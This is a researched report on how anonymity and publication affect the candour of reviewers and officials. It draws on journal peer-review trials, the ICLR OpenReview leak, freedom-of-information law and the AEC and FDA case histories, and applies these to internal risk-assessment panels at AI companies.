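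That trial also could not show how unwilling reviewers behave when they have to sign. Those who refuse may be the ones with most to lose from criticizing a paper honestly, and if a journal made them sign, they might soften their verdicts more than the volunteers did. The journal scored 57 anonymous reviews by people who had refused to take part, and these reviews averaged only 2.78. An editor might conclude from that score that a journal loses little when such reviewers leave.

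Evidence from outside the trials is weaker. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reports at an infectious-disease journal that named its reviewers scored about 5% higher than reports at a microbiology journal that did not, but the two journals also differ in many other ways.

### Posting signed reviews on the web

Most of these trials revealed reviewers' names to only a few people. By late 1999 the *BMJ* routinely gave authors their reviewers' names, and it began a trial of posting signed reports online. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010, *Effect on peer review*) told some reviewers that their signed report might appear on the journal's website beside the finished paper. The others knew that only the authors would see it. Because both groups signed their reports, the trial isolates the effect of a public audience,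 which is why Bruce and colleagues left it out of their pooled figures.

Reviewers whose reports might be posted spent longer on them, an average of 182 minutes against 157 for the others, but what they wrote differed little. Editors' average quality ratings for the two groups differed by 0.04 points. Of the reviewers whose reports might be posted, 62% recommended acceptance, compared with 57% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

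Of the 1,039 people the editors approached for the trial, 568 (55%) declined. However, they did so before learning which group they would join, and the *BMJ* had no figure for how many would have declined an ordinary request at the time. Nobody who had agreed dropped out on learning that their review might be posted. In the journal's everyday reviewing, by contrast, only a handful of reviewers a year gave signing as their reason for declining, according to *Is open peer review the fairest system?* But signing then revealed a reviewer's name only to the authors, since the journal did not yet post reviews routinely.

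Two features of the design may have hidden a larger effect. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans acknowledge that people who agree to public posting may already be careful writers, which leaves little to improve. The journal also posted reviews only of papers it accepted, which were 22% of those in the posting group, and a reviewer who recommended rejection could expect a lower chance of being posted than that. Reviews might have changed more if publication had been certain.

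### Publishing reports without names

The largest study of publishing referees' reports without requiring referees to sign them is *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019). It examined 9,220 submissions and 18,525 completed reviews from before and during a pilot at five journals owned by the scientific publisher Elsevier. From late 2014 to 2017 (one journal started in 2012), the journals published the reports on every accepted paper. Referees could not opt out, but they could choose whether to add their names.

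Referees accepted 43.6% of invitations before the pilot and 30.9% during it, but the pilot probably didn't cause the drop. Journals were sending increasing numbers of invitations, and acceptance may have been falling before the pilot began. When Bravo and colleagues allowed for a steady trend, the odds that a referee would accept fell by about 11% a year, and the pilot had no significant effect. With this kind of model, it can be hard to separate a trend from a policy that covers only the later years. Five similar Elsevier journals, which published no reports, had the same decline, and this is more convincing evidence than the model.

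For referees as a whole, recommendations, time taken and tone also did not change significantly. But referees with neither a doctorate nor a professorship became relatively more willing to review, and their estimated odds of giving a more favourable recommendation roughly doubled. Bravo and colleagues regard these effects as minor. The effects may reflect a change in which junior people agreed to review, but we would also expect them if newcomers felt exposed by publication even when their names were left off.

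Only 8.1% of referees chose to be named, and their recommendations were much more positive than the rest. They chose after finishing their reviews, so the most likely explanation is that people sign when they have something pleasant to say. A newer and much larger study has the same problem. In *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity*, Sahakyan and AlShebli (2025) used language models to classify the tone of about 80,000 published reviews from *Nature Communications* and *PLOS One*. Signed reviews were more appreciative and constructive, asked more questions, and were not significantly less critical. But reviewers decided for themselves whether to sign, and about 6% did at the first journal and 25% at the second, so the comparison can't show whether signing makes reviewers less critical. The study also includes only accepted papers, and a reviewer who softened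 or withheld a fatal objection would be hard to detect in such data.

Journals have moved towards publishing reviewers' reports without reviewers' names. *Nature* made this its rule for all research papers submitted from 16 June 2025, according to Springer Nature's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). If it accepts a paper, it publishes the reports and the authors' replies, and reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise. Authors had been able to opt in since 2020. The publisher calls that trial successful but gives no figures on how reviewers behaved, so the decision mainly shows that the editors expect to keep finding reviewers.

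AI researchers already work under open peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's largest conferences, publishes anonymous reviews of every submission, including those it rejects. NeurIPS, another large conference, publishes reviews of accepted papers and lets authors decide for rejected ones. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,385 people who took part in such conferences, 89% of whom wanted at least some reviews released. About half said that possible publication gave them more reason to write a good review. A third of reviewers feared being identified.

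Rao and colleagues also had an AI system check 4,244 reviews from the two conferences. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct, 2% more complete, and equally well supported. This fits the idea that wider publication encourages care, but the reviews come from different conferences in different years, and both groups of reviewers knew that the public might read them.

The studies suggest that reviewers make more lenient recommendations when the people they judge know their names, and that publishing reports without reviewers' names changes little. The first finding depends on five trials that recorded recommendations, all at medical journals and mostly with volunteers. No randomised trial supports the second, which relies heavily on one publisher's pilot. Research remains thin: *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) gathered 485 studies of open science,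 of which only 16 concerned open evaluation. Both findings are plausible and the evidence for them is fair, but a single good trial could overturn either.

### When reviewers lose their anonymity

In November 2025, thousands of AI researchers lost the anonymity that the Elsevier referees had kept. A bug in OpenReview, the website that the ICLR conference uses for peer review, let people look up the names of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. According to *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident*, someone collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total. Another user, possibly the same person, posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* adds that some reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

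These names were stolen, and reviewers who agree to sign their reviews are in a different position from reviewers whose names a stranger has published. The leak also happened while authors and reviewers were still arguing and scores could still change. The same bug affected ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, but almost all its reviewers had already submitted their final reports. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the impact as very minor. Much of the danger in revealing reviewers' names seems to come from doing so before the decision.

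A reviewer's writing can also identify them without any leak. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) describes a program that tries to match an anonymous review to a paper by the same person, using technical vocabulary and habits of style. Wang and Luo tested it on 298 reviews from journals where reviewers sign, after removing the names. With about 414 candidate papers for each review, the program ranked the right one first 34.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A version with a stronger language model reached 56.4%. The program could still identify some reviewers after an AI system rewrote their text to disguise its style, because the points a reviewer chooses to make are revealing too. The test was somewhat easier than real life, since the right paper was always among the candidates. Even so, leaving a review unsigned now protects a reviewer much less than it protected the Elsevier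 referees in 2015.

### A panel of ten who know each other

Several of the findings from journals change when there are as few reviewers as in an AI company's risk assessment. ICLR drew on 18,054 reviewers in 2026, while a risk assessment might involve ten colleagues who read one another's work.

Most importantly, a journal hides the reviewer's identity from the person under review. An assessor inside a company is reviewing their own employer, who knows who wrote each memo. Removing Adeyemi's name from the published version would not hide it from the head of safety. In that sense, an internal assessor already works under the condition tested in the *BMJ* and psychiatry trials, where the people with the most reason to resent a bad verdict can see the reviewer's name. Those trials suggest that such assessors may be too lenient even if the company publishes nothing.

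Publication without names could still make an internal assessor's position worse. Colleagues would know who raised an objection, and press coverage could turn it from a nuisance into a financial loss for the company. No journal has tested this situation. The closest evidence is the *BMJ*'s 2010 trial, in which authors already knew who their reviewers were and publication only added the public as readers. The trial found no loss of frankness, but those reviewers did not depend on the authors for a salary.

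Outsiders could also guess who wrote a comment without much difficulty. With ten assessors, a random guess is right one time in ten, and if the panel has only one virologist, that person is the obvious author of an objection about how volunteers plan to grow a virus. The *BMJ* was reassured that its confidential system for reporting harm caused by open review received one report in nearly five years. But van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans suggest that general medicine avoided feuds because its reviewers come from a very wide pool, and they urge small specialist journals to run their own trials. Biosecurity experts who can assess an AI model form a much smaller community than physicians.

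Refusals would also matter more on a risk assessment panel than they did at the *BMJ*, where an editor invited the next person on a list of four when a reviewer declined. If the panel's only virologist declines, no one else on it will be able to notice that two hours was too short.

A company that wants to publish objections without names can reduce some of these risks through the design of the panel:

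- It can appoint at least two people from each specialism, so that no objection points to one person. Experts are scarce, and this may be expensive.
- It can publish each objection as a short statement in a common format, with the company's reply, and leave out the original memo. This removes quirks of style, though Wang and Luo's results suggest that the substance will still narrow the field.
- It can apply one rule on names to everybody. If signing were optional, the Elsevier pilot suggests that those who approved would sign and those who objected would not, and readers would soon treat a missing name as a sign of dissent.
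- It can have an outside body choose some of the reviewers and keep their names from the company. Of these measures, only this one reproduces what anonymity does at a journal. It is difficult to arrange for people who need access to confidential models, since the company will want to know whom it is letting in.

Most journals in these studies publish reports only on papers they accept, so the objections that lead to a rejection stay private. If AI companies publish reviews only for models they release, readers will see only the objections that failed to stop a release. A panel with a strong record of preventing mistakes might then look like one that its employer always overrules. ICLR avoids this by also releasing the reviews of rejected papers, but a company may be reluctant to describe a model it has decided to keep secret.

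After the leak, ICLR could no longer trust the latest scores, so it froze discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and restored each review to the version from before the bug appeared. It could restore the reviews only because OpenReview had kept the earlier versions. A company that keeps its assessors' first written views would have the same protection if anyone later claimed that colleagues had pressed an assessor to change one.

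## Interviews, surveys and court rulings on freedom of information and candour

Officials have long warned that freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone request documents from public bodies, push frank discussion off paper. A doubt raised only over the telephone cannot be recovered later, whereas the OpenReview website could restore earlier reviews because the reviewers had typed them in. The laws do not bind private AI companies, although they may cover documents that a company hands to a government. But several countries have had them for decades, and parliaments, courts and academics have examined whether they make officials less candid in writing.

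### The legal claim to a private space

The US Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal agencies' records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 5 includes the "deliberative process privilege", which covers advice and argument inside government. The Department of Justice guide to the exemption lists three purposes: to let junior staff speak frankly to their superiors, to keep proposals private until an agency adopts them, and to stop the public from mistaking a discarded argument for the real reason for a decision. Agencies cited the exemption 81,752 times in fiscal year 2013 and have generally cited it 60,000 to 70,000 times a year since, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for open government.

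The deliberative process privilege covers a document only if staff wrote it before the agency settled its position and as part of the exchange of opinions that led to it. Agencies must generally release any facts they can separate from the advice. A decision does not end the privilege for earlier memos, but the privilege never covers a document that only explains a policy already in force.

In 2016, Congress ended the privilege for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them. That limit is still five times as long as the Federal Reserve's delay in releasing its transcripts. To withhold newer records, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm the interest the privilege protects.

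Judge Millett (2021), in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, applied both tests to documents about an undercover operation. An FBI agent had posed as an Associated Press employee to trick a student who was emailing bomb threats into opening a link. The FBI could withhold a document only if it passed both.

| Document | Privileged? | Harm shown? |
|---|---|---|
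| Emails on how the FBI director should answer press criticism | Yes | Yes |
| Emails on changing the undercover rules | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts of an inspector general's report on the operation | Yes | No |
| The FBI's factual corrections to that report | Not as a whole | No |
| Draft slides explaining existing policy | No | No |

FBI staff entered the factual corrections on a form with spaces for each error, its location and its correction. The form had no apparent room for opinion, so the facts were easy to separate.

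The privilege can also keep a warning from the public. In 2013 two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would jeopardize protected species. Their decision-makers did not approve the drafts, and the Environmental Protection Agency revised the rule after further talks. In 2014 the wildlife agencies issued a final opinion of "no jeopardy". According to the Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, the court decided in 2021, by seven votes to two, that the agencies could withhold the drafts because they had "died on the vine" and never expressed a settled view. The dissenting justices were not convinced that the drafts were so tentative, and argued that a draft opinion of jeopardy normally leaves the other agency with almost as few options as a final one.

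An AI developer could easily produce the same sequence. Assessors judge a model dangerous in an early draft, engineers add a safeguard, and the assessors then rate the risk as low in the published report. Both judgements may be correct, because they concern different versions of the product. But readers who see only the published report may not realise how much the low rating depends on the safeguard.

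The UK's act, in force since 2005, protects deliberation in two sections. Section 35 covers whole classes of central government information, including anything that relates to the formulation of policy. Section 36 also applies to other public bodies, but only where release would be likely to harm the conduct of public affairs, for example by inhibiting frank advice. Under both sections, officials must release the information if the public interest in release outweighs the public interest in secrecy. Under Section 35, they must also give particular regard to the value of publishing background facts. Once the government has made a decision, the exemption for policy formulation no longer covers the statistics behind it.

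People disagree about whether the advice should also be made public once the decision has been taken. The Campaign for Freedom of Information explained in 2015 that the Information Commissioner, who hears appeals, and the tribunals above the commissioner distinguish a "safe space", which protects a live decision from outside interference, from the "chilling effect" on later discussions. The commissioner's guidance gave the safe-space argument little weight after a decision. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016), a review chaired by Lord Burns, thought this misunderstood the purpose of a safe space, because officials who expect publication the day after a decision will not write freely the day before. It recommended changing the law so that a decision alone would not weaken the protection, but the government did not make the change.

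### Asking officials whether they hold back

The most thorough study of the UK law is *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010), from the Constitution Unit at University College London. Between January 2007 and June 2009, starting in the act's third year, researchers interviewed officials and others, surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press articles and appeal rulings. They asked whether the act had made government more open and accountable, and whether it had improved decisions, public understanding, participation and trust. They also examined whether it had harmed civil service neutrality, the Cabinet system or effective government. The Ministry of Justice, which was then responsible for the act, partly funded the work.

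Hazell, Worthy and Glover judged the chilling effect to be negligible to marginal, although some of their interviewees described changes in behaviour. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012), the unit drew on interviews with many central and local officials when it told Parliament in 2012 that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. An investigator who opens the file ten years later may therefore find only a bland note of an objection that the minister heard in full.

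The House of Commons Justice Committee's 2012 inquiry heard 37 witnesses and received 140 written submissions (Kingsley Napley, 2012). The former minister Jack Straw told it that some departments held meetings without minutes for fear of disclosure. Lord O'Donnell, formerly the UK's most senior civil servant, predicted that officials would find ways round the Freedom of Information Act and said, "Things are not going to be written down" (quoted in Civil Service World). When pressed, he offered only isolated examples. Democratic Audit's *The Government's Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards damage* describes one as hypothetical and another as drawn from the highly unusual coalition talks.

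The committee could not conclude with certainty that a chilling effect existed. The Constitution Unit's research conflicted with the testimony of experienced insiders, and the committee saw no reason to think the insiders insincere. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report* adds that the belief that protection is weak is itself harmful and may become self-perpetuating. If that is right, senior people who keep telling their staff that frank memos are dangerous may cause some of the silence they complain about. The committee advised the most senior officials to state plainly that the act already protected frank advice.

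The Burns commission called for evidence in late 2015 and received more than 30,000 responses, nearly all through two campaigns against weakening the act. None of the 172 organisations that replied was a central government department, although it was departments' candour that was most in question. O'Donnell testified again, and Straw was now one of the five commissioners. The commission accepted the need for a safe space, but based its argument mainly on how it expected officials to behave. It found no evidence that the right of access needed to be restricted.

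All of this testimony comes from people with something at stake. Fewer requests would make most officials' work easier, and the newspapers that told the commission how well the act worked depend on it for stories. The officials' evidence is a little stronger when it goes against their interest, as when some apparently admitted to the Constitution Unit that they left things out of the record, which is poor practice.

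### What never reached the file

Researchers cannot solve this problem by examining the files, because they cannot count the memos that officials decided not to write. Office habits also changed for other reasons in the same years. Suppose officials used to write down 60 of every 100 serious objections. A new openness law leads them to leave out 10 of those, but email replaces many telephone calls and adds 15. The archive now holds 65 objections, and a researcher who counts them will conclude that the law did no harm.

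Technology can also hide the effect in the other direction. Britain's inquiries into the Covid pandemic struggled with politicians' missing WhatsApp messages, and PoliticsHome names three ministers who used private email for government business. Some people may use these channels to avoid information requests, but messaging apps are also quick, and the Justice Committee noted that fear of a public inquiry could also discourage record-keeping. PoliticsHome sees signs that the Freedom of Information Act has made officials, as opposed to politicians, more diligent about records. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, warns that private channels now threaten the act's benefits.

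The effect on decisions is even harder to isolate. Worthy told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the UK act had not affected the quality of decisions much, and that so many other things had influenced them that the act could only have been a small part of any change.

Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, so any long-run damage to record-keeping should be visible there. Historians call the feared result "empty archives". Swedish law leaves some room for it, because an internal memo that adds no facts to a case becomes an official document only if the agency files it. Archivists in Sweden have described officials who avoid putting things in writing and, more often, officials who fail to register what they have written. None thought either practice common enough to be a major problem. Euromedia Research Group likewise reports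 some cases in which officials left decisions undocumented to escape scrutiny, but finds that access to most documents remains very good. This evidence is mildly reassuring, but it is testimony, and an archivist is unlikely to notice a missing record unless something else in the file refers to it.

An AI company that planned ahead could collect better evidence than any of these studies. It could ask reviewers for a confidential estimate of the probability of severe harm before they write their memos, then check whether the memos became more reassuring than those estimates once publication began. Embedded evaluators could compare what staff tell them with what the file contains.

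### Open meetings and written votes

In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires federal agencies led by several members to hold most of their meetings in public. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, reviewed the results in 1984. Its *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* found that members had become reluctant to discuss certain important matters together. In some agencies they had turned instead to one-to-one conversations, messages through staff and written memos. ACUS acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure whether decisions had become worse.

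In a later survey of 32 agencies, also described by ACUS, 14 settled more than 75% of their business by written votes on circulated papers, without a meeting. Campaigners for transparency see this as a way round the law, while many agencies say they could not work efficiently otherwise. Both may be right, because written votes suit routine matters and the survey has no figure from before 1976 for comparison.

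These findings fit the models in which committees meet privately before they meet in public. They also complicate the worry about empty archives, because when the law opened meetings, some of the discussion moved onto paper, which left a record. A company that publishes recordings of its panel's meetings should expect some discussion to move into memos. If it publishes the memos instead, reviewers may prefer to talk.

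### How tribunals treat an unsupported warning

Judges have had to weigh warnings about lost candour without good measurements of it. In a 2015 case between the Department of Health and a requester named Lewis, the UK's Upper Tribunal said that each side should try to identify the specific harm or benefit of releasing the information rather than rely on general arguments. The Burns commission endorsed this approach and criticised public bodies that had fought to withhold harmless or factual material merely to avoid setting a precedent.

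The American court in the FBI case was blunter about the FBI's prediction that staff would hesitate to give candid opinions if these might become public. Millett noted that the FBI had used nearly the same wording in 2008, before Congress required proof of harm. The court held that an agency must explain how releasing that particular kind of document would impair later discussions, not just say that it could. The FBI won on the two sets of emails because their context, a crisis over secret tactics still in use, made the harm obvious.

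From 2005 to 2015, UK public bodies won most appeals to the Information Commissioner but did less well at the next stage, the First-tier Tribunal, according to the Burns commission's figures.

| | Appeals decided | Refusal upheld | Partly upheld | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner, section 35 | 213 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Commissioner, section 36 | 339 | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Tribunal, section 35 | 40 | 37.5% | 32.5% | 30% |
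| Tribunal, section 36 | 48 | 31% | 21% | 48% |

In 2006 and 2007 the commissioner fully upheld none of the section 35 refusals in 13 appeals. In 2015 the commissioner fully upheld 24 out of 29. *Note of mtg Lord Burns and ICO* (2015) records the commissioner's view that training and experience might explain the improvement, or that people were now requesting documents of a different age.

Government departments relied on section 35 about 8,000 times in the decade, and the commissioner ordered at least some disclosure in 90 of those cases, or roughly 1%. An official who withheld a frank memo under section 35 therefore ran a small risk of losing on appeal. The Burns commission's reply to this sort of argument was that officials cannot know in advance which papers someone will request. That is a fair point, and it is as much an objection to deciding each case separately as it is to openness.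 A company could remove much of the uncertainty with a fixed rule, such as always publishing formal objections and never publishing notes of meetings.

Risk assessments have been particularly contentious. Two of the seven vetoes issued under the Freedom of Information Act by 2016 concerned them. In 2012 a tribunal considered the Department of Health's registers of the risks of reorganising the National Health Service. It accepted that civil servants need to debate frankly away from the press, but found a strong public interest in disclosure because the government was introducing the reforms so quickly (Kingsley Napley, 2012). The tribunal ordered the release of one register, and ministers vetoed the order.

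Kent County Council told the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (the Burns commission) that staff might keep risks "in their heads" if risk assessments became routinely available. The Open Government Network, a coalition of campaigners, answered that the worst consequences follow when officials can silently ignore a risk. The commission decided that risk assessments needed no special protection. It thought some should stay private, but that those concerning serious risks to public health or life should sometimes be published even if this made officials less candid. AI risk reports deal with risks of this kind.

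### What air accident investigators publish

Protection is best justified in air accident investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. They publish a final report, within a year if possible, with the facts, analysis, causes and safety recommendations.

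Air accident investigators do not normally release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings, and they include extracts in the report only where necessary for the analysis. They also withhold the names of the people involved and the opinions that investigators expressed while analysing the evidence. A court or other authority may order release for another purpose, but only after weighing the benefit against the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

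The practical reason is that a mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt may be the only person who knows it, and has little to gain by telling anyone. If admitting it could lead to prosecution or dismissal, the mechanic may keep quiet, and another aircraft may crash for the same reason. An expert reviewer's position is different because giving an opinion is part of the job, and someone else can often check the reasoning.

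Unlike Annex 13, which mainly protects witnesses, freedom-of-information law therefore mainly protects advisers. Annex 13 also allows formal disagreement to be published. Other countries with a stake in the accident, such as the manufacturer's home country, have 60 days to comment on the draft report. The investigators must either amend the draft to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country wishes, attach them. After Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX without attaching the final American comments, the US National Transportation Safety Board published them itself.

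Nobody has tested how much these protections increase candour. The American board routinely posts interview transcripts online, and its investigations still produce detailed findings. But it can compel witnesses to appear, and people who talk because they have to may not be frank.

Under a similar rule, an AI developer would publish the substance of Adeyemi's objection and the company's reply, and protect an engineer who admits to skipping a test. The comparison is limited because air accident investigators are independent of the airline. An AI company that assesses its own model could label almost anything a witness statement, so an outside body would have to decide what qualifies.

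### Memos that may end up in court

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid written records. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, published or not. If an AI model helped cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would want Adeyemi's memo, because it suggests that the company knew of the danger. The fear is reasonable, since in 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, citing evidence that managers had known of the fuel tank's weakness and of inexpensive ways to correct it.

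Such fears can change a company's habits. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. His ruling described how Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default, trained staff to avoid terms such as "market share", and encouraged them to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. The case concerned competition, not safety, but Google also develops frontier AI models, and employees who have learned to write defensively about one subject may do so about another.

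Publishing only conclusions does little to remove this fear, since a court can obtain the unpublished memo too. To keep the memo out of court, the company would have to avoid writing it or delete it early, and both are risky. Duties to keep records, such as the ten-year rule in the EU's Code of Practice, limit deletion, and a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, an American judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. A memo with a careful reply can also help the defence by showing that managers took the objection seriously.

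Lawmakers can let the public read a safety analysis while limiting its use in court. In the United States, anyone can read the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but nobody may use them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A 2005 law similarly protects the analyses of errors that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations, but leaves patients' ordinary medical records available to their lawyers. A law for AI could give published external reviews the same kind of protection. Protecting an AI company's own memos would be harder to defend, because injured people might have no other proof that the company knew of the danger.

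## Case histories from nuclear, drug, cancer and climate assessment

Some companies fear that a frank risk assessment will be used against them in court. Four public bodies had the same worry about their opponents and handled their records differently. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concealed an assessment, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published one along with its own reviewers' objections. The World Health Organization's cancer agency published its reasons but kept its drafts private. The United Nations' climate panel publishes drafts, criticism and replies, but negotiates its summaries in closed meetings.

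### The reactor study that the AEC would not release

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, much as an AI developer both sells a model and judges its safety. In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover up to $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers. A congressional committee wanted to know what an accident could do, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote a report, WASH-740. They estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Their educated guess at the chance of a major accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

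The act would stop covering new reactors in August 1967. In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the study before seeking an extension of the act, and Commissioner James Ramey said it would. The AEC's head of reactor research had already warned Congress that the same methods might give worse results for larger reactors (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

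The official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, quotes the internal papers at length. When the AEC's steering committee first met, on 5 August 1964, members agreed that the update should be as objective as possible. They also discussed how the answer should sound, before anyone had calculated it. They wanted to avoid "over-pessimism", which could turn the public against nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which could look like a whitewash.

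The Brookhaven team declined to estimate probabilities because it lacked data, and assumed that the reactor's safety systems would fail. One early calculation gave up to 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualties because the figures were uncertain and would cause alarm. AEC officials complained that a study on these terms was pointless. David Okrent, who represented the AEC's safety advisers on the committee, grumbled that colleagues seemed to "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities".

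No other group could reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95% certainty only that the chance was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. That is roughly the limit of what 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe can establish, since the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of years. Estimates based on expert judgement went as low as one in a billion. If a catastrophe killed 45,000 people, the first figure would allow up to 90 expected deaths per reactor per year, and the second would imply one death in about 22,000 reactor-years. Because the AEC had no good probability to combine with the casualty figure, that figure revealed little about the risk.

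The AEC also had reasons to want both a high damage estimate and a low one. A high estimate would support the case for government insurance, which the industry would hardly need if safety systems kept accidents from doing much damage outside the plant. But it would also help opponents of new reactors, including the coal industry. In December 1964 Clifford Beck, the official in charge of the update, proposed two publications. The first would be a short summary saying that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957, without giving figures. The second, some months later, would contain the calculations without connecting them to the insurance question. Beck denied wanting to hide anything. Brookhaven's draft summary, finished in January 1965, said that damage could "conceivably" be substantially greater than before. The team separately estimated $17 billion in damage, with significant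 contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. Its chairman suggested telling Congress only that the study was unfinished and that the consequences appeared "somewhat greater". Many delegates at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society wanted the AEC to abandon the update, arguing that people had usually quoted the 1957 report out of context.

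Commissioner John Palfrey opposed withholding the study. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while arguing that their owners still needed protection from liability. Palfrey thought this amounted to saying that the risk was small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies to bear, and that withholding the study would make the AEC look even worse. He lost the argument, and on 18 June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter that stressed how unlikely a major accident was and gave no damage estimate.

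The letter was accurate, if vague, but the AEC then concealed the study itself. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to write about it. In August the campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, and Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen published an article in October accusing the AEC of suppressing the study, so the public could know within months that something was missing, but not what it was.

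Senator Mike Gravel asked for the update in 1970. The AEC refused but promised a new study. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue for the papers, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release them. The campaign group WISE International credits the release to a freedom-of-information request from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which may be the same episode.

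The NRC's official history concludes that the AEC did not deprive engineers of vital new insights by withholding the papers, since everyone knew that a larger reactor held more radioactive material. It still calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", because too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret.

A letter from Oswego, New York, eight miles from the Nine Mile Point reactors, shows most clearly how much the concealment hurt the AEC. On 11 November 1974, the day after the *New York Times* reported the suppression, Caplan (1974), the president of a local environmental group, demanded public hearings on three reactors at the site, two of them already built. Caplan acknowledged that regulators did not normally reopen such matters but argued that the suppression of evidence required an exception. If the AEC had published its uncertain estimate in 1965, it would have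 had to defend only the estimate, and not also the decision to hide it.

The disclosure also had an unplanned benefit. According to Wellock, the prospect of headlines helped persuade reluctant commissioners to back a much larger study of accident probabilities, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. They expected it to confirm that a major accident was about a one-in-a-million event. The draft of August 1974 instead put the chance at one in 17,000, about 60 times higher, and traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error, both of which contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Outsiders' demands for the record had therefore pushed the AEC to test a reassuring but mistaken belief. Publishing in 1965 would probably not have produced these findings any sooner, because the computers and operating data that Rasmussen needed did not yet exist.

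### A drug approved over its reviewers' objections

US law limits the FDA's freedom to conceal disagreements. Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, when the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the main documents from its review, normally within 30 days. One of these is a summary review, which must note disagreements within the review team, describe how the agency resolved them and explain any refusal to concur. It is due within 48 hours unless it needs redaction. Nobody, including the reviewer, may alter a scientific review once it is final. The published list of staff who took part in the decision includes only those who agree to be named. The duty to publish applies to approvals, so a dispute that ends in rejection can stay private.

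In 2016 this rule made an unusually bitter dispute public. Sarepta Therapeutics had applied to sell eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease lack a working form of dystrophin, a muscle protein, and usually die young. The main study had 12 subjects. Four FDA officials signed the *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016), which was written for the outside experts who advise on such drugs. RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA's briefing papers strongly criticised how Sarepta had run the study, and that the company and the boys' families criticised the papers in turn. On 25 April the advisers voted against the drug.

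Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen despite reviewers' objections. She reasoned that the drug raised dystrophin in some patients and that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Ellis Unger, the director of the office that had overseen the review, thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% to change the course of the disease. He appealed in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016), a signed 27-page document dated 18 July. RAPS quotes his statement that the review team across five FDA divisions and offices considered the drug's effectiveness unproven at the dose studied.

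An internal board then examined whether the drug centre had considered all the relevant evidence. Its chair, Luciana Borio, wrote that Woodcock's actions might have "chilled scientific debate" and made the review team participate less towards the end, according to BioPharma Dive. Board members were also concerned about Woodcock's apparent interest in whether Sarepta could afford to keep developing the drug. The commissioner, Robert Califf, found that Woodcock had acted within a centre director's responsibilities. On 16 September he deferred to her judgement, saying he lacked the technical expertise to overrule it, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The FDA required a further trial and released the memos when it announced the approval.

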